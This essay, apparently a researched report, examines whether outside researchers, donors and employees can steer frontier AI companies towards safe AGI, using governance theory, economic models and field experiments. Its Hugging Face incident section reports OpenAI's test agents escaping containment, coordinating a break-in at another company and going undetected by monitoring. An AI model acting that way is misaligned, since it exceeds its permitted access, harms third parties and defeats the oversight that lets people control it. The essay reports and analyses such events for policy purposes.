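# Whether outsiders can steer a company's AI research towards safe artificial general intelligence

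## What outsiders want to change, and what would count as steering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others, known as frontier AI companies, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their decisions affect many people who have no part in making them. Some of those people try to change the decisions: safety researchers at nonprofits and universities, donors who fund such research, and employees who share their worries but have no vote on strategy. Steering a company here means causing a lasting change in what it researches, how fast it goes or what safeguards it works under, which it would not have made otherwise.

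AGI has no agreed definition, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many of the proposed definitions come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind uses a scale rather than a threshold, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes as grading how well a system performs, how broadly, and with how much autonomy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and scores OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Less than a year later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was not unreasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according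 to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Outsiders can't easily hold a company to a promise to do something "before AGI" if the company also decides what AGI is, because the promise has no fixed deadline. The term once had legal weight because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on it, but Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports Brockman's remark that it is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Outsiders do better to ask for commitments that someone can date and check.

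General-purpose AI research means building one model that can do many kinds of task. Outsiders are trying to influence decisions about how to design the model's internals (its architecture), how much computing power to use to train it, which tests it must pass, and when staff or customers may use it.

### Who decides

In an ordinary company, executives make these decisions, the board appoints the chief executive and is ultimately responsible for the company, and shareholders elect the board. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, call management "perhaps the most important" actor because it sets policy, runs the processes and shapes the culture. Shareholders can replace a board that ignores them, but this is expensive and rare. Activist investors across all industries launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won 76 board seats.

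Some companies are also structured so that ordinary shareholders cannot control them. When Cihon, Schuett and Baum were writing, the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent, held most of the votes without owning most of the shares, and Facebook (now Meta) had a similar structure. An investor who disagrees with the founders can speak at the annual meeting and propose a resolution, but the resolution will probably fail.

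### The outsiders

Cihon, Schuett and Baum sort everyone who can affect how a company handles AI into nine groups. They class three as inside the company (managers, workers and investors) and six as outside it: corporate partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media, and governments.

Most external safety researchers fall under nonprofits, a category that includes universities and think tanks. Donors fund the nonprofits and are not a separate category, but they count as investors if their money buys a stake in the company. Some nonprofits also take money from the AI companies they study.

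Sympathetic employees are workers, and this map counts everyone inside the company as an insider. For steering, the distinction that matters is between people who have the right to decide strategy and people who do not. A safety researcher at OpenAI may know far more than a professor does about what the company is training, but she still has to persuade someone, as the professor does, and the people she has to persuade can fire her. Cihon, Schuett and Baum similarly define workers as people without managerial authority, and they include lower and middle managers in relation to top management. They also point to real sources of strength for workers. AI talent was scarce when they wrote, and management leaves many details of design to the people who do the work.

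Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they call a pretext. Either way, the dismissals showed the weakness of their position, since they could advise on company policy but not set it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that they then published a letter urging the company to keep working with third-party researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and to let its safety staff talk openly with safety researchers outside the company.

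A board member is a borderline case. She has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but she shares it with the other directors. She also often depends on the executives for information, so they may hold real authority, the effective control over a decision. Whether she counts as an outsider should depend on how the change came about. A majority vote by the board for a new safeguard is the company's own decision, not outside steering. But if a director without the votes persuades the chief executive to adopt the same safeguard, she has steered the company as an outsider would.

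### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have contained them. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just launched, and one that OpenAI called "an even more capable pre-release model", as quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI asked to examine part of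 the record, counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had not intended any of this, and its monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. Later that month, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators wider access.

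### Five levels of effect

Outsiders ask for very different things, and a company can grant some of them with almost no sacrifice. It helps to rank the possible effects by how much the company gives up.

1. Access and conversation. The company takes meetings, answers letters, or lets outsiders look at its systems. This costs staff time and some risk of leaks. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", though Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that it told employees not to share model architectures with them.
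2. Public statements. The company says that it agrees, or publishes principles. The cost comes later, as embarrassment, if it does otherwise. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they agreed with the three dismissed researchers that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry, OpenAI included; ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the text.
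3. Procedures. The company binds itself to a review, a test or a sign-off before it may take some step. In 2019 OpenAI set up a review of the social effects of each partial release of its language model GPT-2 before it decided on the next one.
4. Money, staff and release dates. The company forgoes revenue, moves people or computing power to safety work, or ships later. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 only after a delay that the US government had requested on national security grounds.
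5. The direction and pace of research. The company drops a line of work that it believes would pay, or slows down. The dismissed researchers had objected to new architectures that might make models more capable and harder to understand. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI had recently made a change to its architecture that may have that effect.

The order is rough, since a review that can stop a launch may cost more than a few extra hires. Access and public statements may lead to steering but are not steering by themselves, since the research can go on as before. A procedure counts as steering when it can hold up research or a launch. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's principles of April 2026 mention working with governments and others to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further", but this statement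 doesn't change the pace of research until someone acts on it, for example by stopping a training run.

Outsiders also see less as the stakes rise. Cihon, Schuett and Baum observe that press coverage and public pressure focus more on products already in use than on basic research. Employees are the exception because they work where the early choices are made. Even so, the July letter bypassed their managers. Wang, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, described it as a petition to the US government with 1,386 signatures, and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier companies.

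### Four tests of attribution

If a company does roughly what outsiders asked, attribution means showing that the outsiders caused the change. This requires four separate checks.

Evidence that a company changed has to come from comparing its conduct before and after it came under pressure. In 2018 Microsoft employees published a letter asking the company to abandon its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft's president responded by setting out the company's policy on military work, but Microsoft went on bidding, so its conduct did not change.

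One test of steering is whether the outsiders' request came before the company's decision, which is often hard to establish. On 24 July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details of the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had said in "a new statement today" that it would publish a technical report. This may have been a concession to the demand, or OpenAI may have already promised the report. OpenAI's own page about the incident, dated 21 July, contains almost the same promise above an update marked 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). If the promise was there from the start, it came before the Fortune story, but perhaps not if someone added it on 24 July. Only a dated copy of the page would settle the order.

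Most claims of influence are hard to establish because the change might have happened anyway. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned against Amazon's sale of facial recognition to governments, and hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter against selling it to the police. Shareholder resolutions followed in 2019 and 2020. All of these efforts failed. Then in 2020, amid the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling the technology to police forces, and Amazon and Microsoft soon did the same. Cihon, Schuett and Baum think the ACLU's campaign may have laid the groundwork, but they allow that each company might have acted without it, given the protests. The same difficulty applies to anything OpenAI did after July 2026, because its agents had just broken into someone else's systems, which gave the company its own reasons to be more careful.

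One test of outside influence is whether a change lasts when keeping it would hurt the company, such as when a rival has released something better or the new safeguard is about to hold up a product. A company has little reason to refuse a change that has no downside, so agreeing to one is weak evidence of influence. Wang wrote "Let's see how that pans out" on X after OpenAI's leaders endorsed the recommendations in the dismissed researchers' letter.

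A company's own explanation is limited evidence of why it acted. Understanding AI points out that if the October dismissals were retaliation, OpenAI would have had strong incentives not to admit it. Explanations of good behaviour are unreliable for the same reason. A firm may claim that it had planned a safeguard all along, to avoid inviting more pressure, or it may thank outside experts in order to look open. The tests can also miss real influence, since an employee's remark in a project meeting may change a design and leave no trace. The choice of request also skews the results. Cihon, Schuett and Baum distinguish cooperative work, which stays within what a company is willing to support, from adversarial work, which pushes for what it does not want. Cooperative outsiders will often see the company do as they asked, but will find it hard to show that it wouldn't have done so anyway. Adversarial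 outsiders will see this less often, but when they do, they can more easily show that their pressure made the difference.

To see how the tests work together, suppose a company called Corvane lets its engineers use each new model on the day training ends. In March, a group of outside researchers asks Corvane to wait 21 days so that a separate team can first test whether the model sabotages work. In June, Corvane publishes a rule requiring a 21-day wait, and the group's donors count it as a success.

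Corvane's records show that the four models before the rule went into use at once, while the next three waited 21 days each, or 63 days in all. The order of events also seemed to support the researchers' claim to have caused the change, until a lawsuit revealed a January memo in which a Corvane manager had already proposed a 14-day wait. The researchers can therefore claim at most 7 days per model, or 21 of the 63. Two rivals that received no letter introduced waits the same summer, after an accident at a fourth company, and one chose 14 days while the other chose 21. Two cases are too few to estimate how likely Corvane was to choose 21 days without the letter, but they show that a company could do so. However, someone who was in the meeting where Corvane made the decision remembers people arguing about the third week with the letter in front of them. One could reasonably credit the researchers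 with all of the extra week or with half of it.

The following spring a competitor releases a stronger model. Corvane cuts the wait to 5 days and leaves it there, shorter than its manager had proposed before the researchers wrote their letter. The letter probably delayed three models by some days each, but it did not steer Corvane.

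## Theory: when people without authority affect decisions

Economists and sociologists have several models of how people without the authority to make a decision can still affect it. They built most of these models to explain ordinary firms, and no model can prove that anyone steered a particular AI company. But the models help in judging where outside influence is likely, and so how much evidence to demand from someone who claims it.

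### Advice to someone who hasn't decided

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how a subordinate can control a decision that his superior has the right to make. Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who works for her, such as a board and its managers or a thesis adviser and her student. Several projects look alike to both of them at first. One would suit the principal best, one would suit the agent best, and some are so bad that neither would pick a project at random. Each can spend effort on finding out which project is which, and learns either everything or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

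If the principal finds out, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent thinks. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. If neither finds out, they do nothing. The agent's proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e. With E = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the principal makes her own choice in 60 per cent of cases, the agent's proposal decides in 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5), and nothing happens in the other 20 per cent.

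She accepts his proposal only if their interests are close enough. Aghion and Tirole measure closeness by the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. If that share is 0.7 and her own favourite would earn her 100, his would earn her 70 on average, so she is right to accept it when she knows nothing herself. If his favourite would lose her money on average, she would refuse, and his 20 per cent would fall to zero.

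Applying the formula to outsiders is an adaptation, and it probably overstates their influence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal hires the agent to look for projects and always hears what he proposes, but nobody at an AI company has to read a professor's report. If executives seriously consider only one in four outside proposals, the 0.2 becomes 0.05. The principal in the model also does nothing when nobody has advice for her, while an AI company without advice goes on training its next model. Outsiders often want a company not to do something, so they have to displace a plan that already has supporters inside.

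The two probabilities also depend on each other. The principal investigates more when she has more at stake, and less when she trusts the agent and expects him to be well informed. The agent makes less effort when she is likely to overrule him. This is discouraging for outsiders, because the decisions they care about most, such as whether to train a much larger model, are the ones that executives study hardest. If E = 0.9, even an outsider who knew everything would decide only one case in ten.

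Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that help the subordinate. A superior who oversees too many matters can't investigate each one, and a superior who must decide quickly makes only a cursory check. So a company in a hurry may adopt whatever proposal is ready. But an employee is more likely than a professor to have one ready, since employees learn earlier what the company is about to decide.

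An employee may also have reasons to withhold information. In the model, a subordinate whose aims are far from his superior's does better if the superior stays uninformed, because she can use what he tells her to overrule him. A safety researcher might likewise withhold an early result if he expects his managers to use it to justify a launch he opposes.

In the model, E is the chance that the principal knows the best option. This definition fits AI companies badly, because an executive who is certain is equally hard to advise whether right or wrong. For outsiders, E is better read as the chance that executives have already settled on an answer.

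Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect to be refused. Similarly, a company that has rejected few outside requests may be open to advice, or outsiders may have learned not to make requests it would reject.

### Advice from someone with different aims

A company that knows its adviser wants something different will discount what she tells it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how far this discounting goes. In the model, a sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk because sending it has no direct effect on either of them and the receiver can't check it.

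Suppose a new AI model's danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The company wants its precautions to match the danger exactly. A safety researcher who has studied the model wants them higher by b. In the standard version, set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), each side's loss is the square of the distance between the precautions it wants and those the company takes. Economists call this combination of equally likely values and squared losses the uniform-quadratic case.

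If the company believed every number the researcher gave, she would add b to each of them. The company would expect this and subtract b, she would add more, and the company would soon learn nothing from her exact numbers. Sobel and Crawford prove that she can credibly report only which of a few intervals the danger lies in.

The size of b limits the number of intervals. When the researcher reports an interval, the company sets its precautions at the midpoint. If the danger lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, she must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise she would send the wrong one for dangers close to the boundary. Her preferred level of precaution at that point (the boundary plus b) must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length d, N intervals have a total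 length of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the researcher can use at most three different messages. With b = 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, which isn't below 1, so she sends the same message whatever the danger is. The company learns nothing from it and sets its precautions at 0.5, as it would have done without her.

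The three intervals at b = 0.05 run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. The researcher can report low danger fairly precisely, but her most alarming message covers more than half the scale. A company that knows she leans towards caution learns more from her reassurances than from her warnings, which is a problem for safety researchers because their warnings matter most.

Outsiders have some ways round the problem. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) find in *Straight Talk* that letting the two sides talk for many rounds before the receiver acts can improve the outcome when b is between 1/8 and about 0.35. That range includes 0.25, so an adviser whose single message would be worthless may still convey some information in a long conversation. Talk achieves nothing if the two sides' interests are directly opposed, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. A company can also consult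 several advisers. Battaglini (2002) shows in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that the receiver may then be able to learn everything they know, if the question has several dimensions.

The most practical remedy is evidence the company can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Aghion and Tirole similarly distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify immediately, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A test that a company's engineers can run themselves is hard information. The motives of the researcher who gives it to them matter much less, though they still matter a little because she chose which test to show them.

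An outsider could also reduce b by asking for less. A company will believe an adviser who wants nearly what it wants, and her information may still change what it does. But she would no longer be asking for the precautions that the company would not choose even if it knew everything she knows.

### Leaving, arguing and withholding

The outsiders discussed so far could offer only information. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or argue for change, which he called voice. Both customers and members can do either. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a later discussion of his theory, Hirschman recalls that he had treated exit as generally involving no sacrifice unless loyalty held people back, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. He adds that this sacrifice can turn into a benefit, so people may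 speak up more than he had first thought. For example, an employee who organises a petition may value being with colleagues who agree with her.

A complaint counts for more if the person making it could easily leave, but people who leave stop complaining. A safety researcher with offers from other companies is in a strong position to argue with her managers. If she and the colleagues who agree with her leave, the company keeps the staff who didn't share their worries. Employers can also force people to leave, as OpenAI did when it dismissed its three safety researchers.

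Outsiders can stop cooperating with a company, although they can't resign from it. A university researcher can decline to test the company's next model or refuse to let it mention her review of the last one. A donor can refuse the next grant. Whether a refusal has any effect depends on what the company loses by it. This is the subject of resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed in *The External Control of Organizations*.

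Pfeffer and Salancik built on the sociologist Richard Emerson's account of power. In that account, A has power over B if A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere (summarised in Davis and Cobb, 2009, *Resource Dependence Theory*). Two parties can have power over each other. General Motors depended on Fisher Body for car bodies, because no other company made them in such numbers, and Fisher Body depended on General Motors as its main customer.

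Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, explains that for an organisation to depend on an outside supplier, the resource must be important, the supplier must be free to withhold it, and the organisation must have few alternatives. Every company needs electricity, for instance, but a power company can't just refuse to sell it, so it has little influence over how its customers behave. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, adds that a resource can be critical even if it makes up a very small part of an organisation's costs, as long as the organisation couldn't function without it.

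Researchers are free to withhold skills that are important to an AI company, but the company can usually replace any one of them. It can't easily replace hundreds at once, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 after it dismissed Altman. Jaquette describes this kind of coalition as a standard way for the weaker side to gain power, since it removes the stronger side's alternatives. External researchers find it harder to form one, because a company that wants its model tested needs only one qualified group to agree to test it. They may also depend on the company more than it depends on them. An evaluator that needs access to unreleased models has a reason to report its findings tactfully.

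Donors' money matters most when a company is small, as OpenAI was when it received a large grant in 2017. A donor who gives 10 million dollars a year supplies a fifth of a 50-million-dollar budget, and the company would notice if she stopped. If the budget grows to 10 billion dollars, the same gift is a thousandth of it. A donor loses control of money once she has paid it, so instalments give her more leverage than a lump sum. After the company has outgrown its donors, they can still usefully pay outside researchers, so that those researchers don't need the company's money.

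Public trust is a resource that a company may badly need to win customers or keep governments friendly, but it is spread across millions of people, and no one can withdraw it on their behalf. A respected evaluator can still affect it by publishing criticism or refusing an endorsement. A refusal should hurt the company more after something has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI had more use for METR's and Redwood's opinion after its agents broke into Hugging Face than it had a month earlier.

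The theory also applies within an organisation. Nienhüser reports that departments gain power if they can cope with the organisation's most critical problems, so a big change in the law strengthens the lawyers. A safety team should likewise gain influence when an accident or a new law makes safety failures expensive, and may lose it when the danger of embarrassment has passed.

Managers have reason to resist demands, because giving in encourages others to make more. Nienhüser lists the alternatives that Pfeffer and Salancik describe: managers can create the impression that they have already met a demand, control the relevant information, choose the criteria for judging success, or bring in their own expert. An AI company that does these things with safety work is safety-washing, which means using safety work or safety partners to look more careful than it is. Managers can also invite a critic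 onto the board. Davis and Cobb call this a risky strategy for the organisation, which trades some of its sovereignty for support. The critic also takes a risk, since she acquires an interest in the organisation's success. A textbook by Scott and Davis quotes Pfeffer and Salancik's view that large organisations are better able to resist immediate pressure.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Nienhüser judges it well confirmed overall, but notes that it doesn't predict when an organisation will comply with a demand and when it will evade one. Davis and Cobb point out that the early studies compared whole industries, and a pattern among industries needn't hold among the firms in them. Those studies appeared to show competitors sharing directors, although American law has forbidden this since 1914. The industry categories were probably too broad, since one put the chemical company DuPont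 together with the cosmetics company Avon. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) cites Pfeffer himself for the worry that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". The theory is more reliable for working out who has leverage over an AI company than for predicting whether the company will give way.

### If rivals carry on

Outsiders may persuade one company without making the world any safer, because the company's rivals can go on as before. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise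 causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards the rival. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1. μ is the highest capability a team can have, so a high μ means skill counts for more than cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams each choose 0.4.

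Steering a single company becomes dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then win with a safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity. If it is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it chooses 0.3. Suppose outsiders persuade it to commit to 0.5 instead. The second team can now win with any safety level below 0.2, and it will, because it prefers a small chance of its own success to none. The winner's safety level is then just under 0.2 instead of 0.3, so the outsiders have made a disaster more likely.

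This result depends on the harsh assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that every precaution slows the team that takes it. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, suggests that developers may have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work at all. A company doesn't fall behind by adopting a safeguard of that kind, and its rivals will want it too. The model is most relevant to safeguards that take time or computing power and don't improve the product.

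Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. If that is right, outsiders who campaign for openness would do better to ask companies to publish more about their safeguards than about how capable the next model is.

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise people in government against any plan that needs Sam Altman to agree to it. They believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would destroy the world if any company built it soon. They argue that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, OpenAI and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him, and that if he succeeded, another company or country would build superintelligence instead.

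They add that the heads of the leading companies, as of 2025, don't seem honest enough to make deals with, though they say they would like to be wrong. They make a partial exception, with low confidence, for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They conclude that governments should agree on a worldwide halt, with advice from experts on chips, data centres and monitoring, and that the AI companies should have no veto over it.

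The first part of their argument is that a chief executive may lack real authority over many decisions he has the formal right to make. He needs staff, investors and suppliers of computing power to carry out those decisions, and they can stop him. So outsiders who persuade him may still not change what the company does.

A leading company may still be worth persuading even if it can't stop the race alone. It can set norms by showing that a safeguard is practical, which makes it harder for rivals to claim otherwise and may lead them to copy it. Altman's promise in September 2026 to follow Anthropic on access for evaluators is a small example, though access is easy to promise. A leading company can also support regulation that binds everyone, which would help in the racing model. Suppose a law forbids any team to go below a safety level of 0.8. The leader, still 0.3 ahead, can now take full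 precautions and win, because the second team can no longer close the gap by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by agreeing to move away from the level of safety that competition would produce.

The reply works only if someone enforces the law, and companies that help to write a law may weaken it. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a plan is poor if it fails when one company refuses. This is a reason not to depend on a company's consent, but a government can still accept a company's support. Their argument also applies less to smaller aims. A company that tests its models more carefully before its own engineers use them may prevent an accident in its own systems, whatever its rivals do.

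### Four predictions

If these models describe AI companies reasonably well, the evidence from real cases should show the following.

1. Outsiders matter most where executives have no settled view. Advice should have more effect on a new question, such as how to test whether a model sabotages work, than on a training run that the company has already paid for. Companies that often dropped funded plans on advice alone would be evidence against this.
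2. Advice carries less as aims diverge. Companies should listen more to friendly advisers than to hostile ones, and the gap should be smaller where they can check the evidence for themselves.
3. Leverage follows irreplaceable resources. Staff who act together should achieve more than staff who resign one at a time, and donors should lose influence as a company finds other money. A small donor who won large concessions from a rich company would be hard to explain.
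4. Gains weaken as competition raises their cost. A safeguard that delays launches should be most at risk when a rival catches up, and should last longer if the rival has to adopt it too.

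## Field experiments on outside pressure in other industries

To test predictions like these, researchers need to know what a company would have done without outside pressure. In a field experiment, they take a large group of companies, put pressure on some chosen at random, and leave the rest alone as a control group. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, such as what their managers were already planning. The control group therefore shows roughly what the pressured companies would have done anyway.

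The comparison can mislead when the people who apply the pressure also choose the targets. *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) describes this problem among asset managers, who invest other people's money and often ask companies to change their conduct. Asset managers can talk to a company's executives, so they may know what it is about to do, and they look successful if they ask for that. Studies based on their records may therefore measure how well they predict companies' actions rather than how much they influence them. A safety researcher with friends inside an AI company could, in good faith, mistake prediction for influence in the same way, by recommending a safeguard that she has heard is under discussion.

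Economists have run experiments of this kind on companies in other industries, using letters, public complaints and changes to the way auditors work.

### A letter with a small penalty behind it

Heeb and Kölbel worked with a provider of climate indices, which list companies and the proportions in which funds tracking the index hold their shares. The provider's rules gradually remove companies that lack a science-based climate target, a plan for cutting emissions that the nonprofit Science Based Targets initiative has checked against the goals of the Paris Agreement. The indices included 1,227 companies that had not yet committed to setting a target. The provider could write to only 300 of them, so Heeb and Kölbel chose 300 in total, drawing at random within each country. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the board chair of each chosen company, explained the rule, and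 asked the company to commit by the end of the year.

After a year, 63 of the 300 companies (21.0 per cent) had made a commitment or set a target, compared with 146 of the other 927 (15.7 per cent). If the letters had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large only 3.6 per cent of the time. The best estimate is that a letter raised a company's probability of committing by a third, but the 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 6 to 64 per cent.

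At the control group's rate, about 47 of the 300 companies would have committed without a letter, so the letters account for about 16 of the 63 commitments. A campaigner who sent the same letters without a control group could have claimed credit for all 63, overstating her influence almost fourfold. Even a good experiment can't show whether a letter changed a particular company's decision.

At first, a company only has to sign a standard letter promising to submit a target within 24 months. If it misses the deadline, the initiative publicly lists it as "removed". After one year, the companies that had received letters were no more likely than the control group to have a verified target (4.0 per cent against 4.5 per cent). The provider had obtained public statements but had not yet steered the companies.

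In an updated working paper, *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, Kölbel and Heeb (2024) report that the letters raised the share of companies with a commitment or target by 6.4 percentage points within two years, and cut companies' reported emissions by about 18 per cent after four years. The second figure is surprisingly large. If it is an average over all the companies that received letters, the extra commitments alone can't explain it, because 6.4 per cent of companies could lower the average by only about 6.4 per cent even if they stopped emitting altogether. Either the letters also affected companies whose commitments they did not change, or the estimate is too high. The estimate also relies on emissions data that companies report themselves.

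The provider had published its rules and applied them to every company, so the control companies faced the same penalty. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a personal reminder to an existing threat, not the effect of the threat alone or of a letter with no threat behind it. The threat was also fairly mild. Funds that directly tracked the provider's climate indices held a little over 100 million dollars. Institutions with several trillion dollars had licensed the indices, but neither Heeb and Kölbel nor the companies had a reliable figure for how much of that money followed the indices.

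An outsider with no power to punish an AI company could copy this approach by pointing to somebody else's rule. She might write to the board that a large customer will soon buy only from developers that let outsiders test their models. This should work better on a board that hasn't noticed the rule than on executives who know it well. Heeb and Kölbel left some of the world's largest emitters out of their sample because a powerful investor coalition, Climate Action 100+, was already pressing them, so one more letter would have made little difference. Frontier AI companies hear about safety from governments, journalists and their own staff, so they are probably more like those excluded emitters than like the companies in the sample.

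### Public and private complaints

The Chinese government requires 24,620 of the country's most polluting plants to carry monitors, and it publishes their emissions hour by hour. Many plants break emission limits anyway, because local regulators also want economic growth and have a lot of discretion over penalties. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022; final version by Buntaine and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*, 2024) tested whether complaints from citizens would help.

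The researchers randomly assigned one-seventh of the plants to a control group, five-sevenths to private complaints and one-seventh to public complaints. From May to December 2020, volunteers complained when a plant outside the control group broke a limit, up to about once a week for each plant. Private complaints went to the local regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or to the plant by telephone. For public complaints, volunteers posted nearly the same words on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the regulator's account.

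On an average day, 94 in every 10,000 control plants broke a limit. Private complaints lowered this by about 24 per cent, to 71, and public complaints by about 62 per cent, to 36. Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent. Any effect of private complaints on emissions was too small to distinguish from chance.

To find out why publicity helped, Buntaine and colleagues hired a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to a random half of the Weibo posts. The regulator became 40 per cent more likely to reply to a promoted post, and nearly 65 per cent more likely to inspect the plant. Officials had told the researchers that they wanted above all to prevent unrest over pollution, because several directors of local environmental bureaus had lost their jobs over it. Plants that made finished goods didn't respond consistently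 more than other plants, though they might have cared more about their public image. Publicity seems to have worked mainly by worrying the regulator, which could then punish the plant.

This makes the result weaker evidence for open letters to AI companies than it first appears. The volunteers addressed their public posts to an official who could inspect and fine, and they complained about breaches of existing law that anyone could verify from government data. An outsider who publicly criticises an AI company for something legal has no such official to put pressure on. She may still influence customers or staff, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it. The volunteers also gave up nothing by posting on Weibo as strangers, whereas a researcher who publicly criticises a company may lose access to its models or meetings with its engineers.

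The study does support going public when a regulator has the power to act but fails to use it. For example, if a law obliges an AI company to follow its own safety policy, outsiders who find a breach should probably make their complaint to the regulator visible to voters.

Pressure on some plants could have let others pollute more if regulators had simply moved their inspectors around. To test this, the researchers assigned 95 per cent of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Control plants in the 95 per cent cities did no worse than those in the 70 per cent cities, so the complaints seem to have increased regulators' total effort.

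### Who appoints and pays the auditor

A 1996 court order in the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have an outside firm audit them every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that an audit often cost less than measuring the pollution would have, which suggests that auditors sometimes didn't measure it. Repeat measurements by an independent agency at plants under this system showed that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below the limit, where they would look more believable.

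Formal safeguards had not prevented this. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But an auditor who reported honestly risked losing the client.

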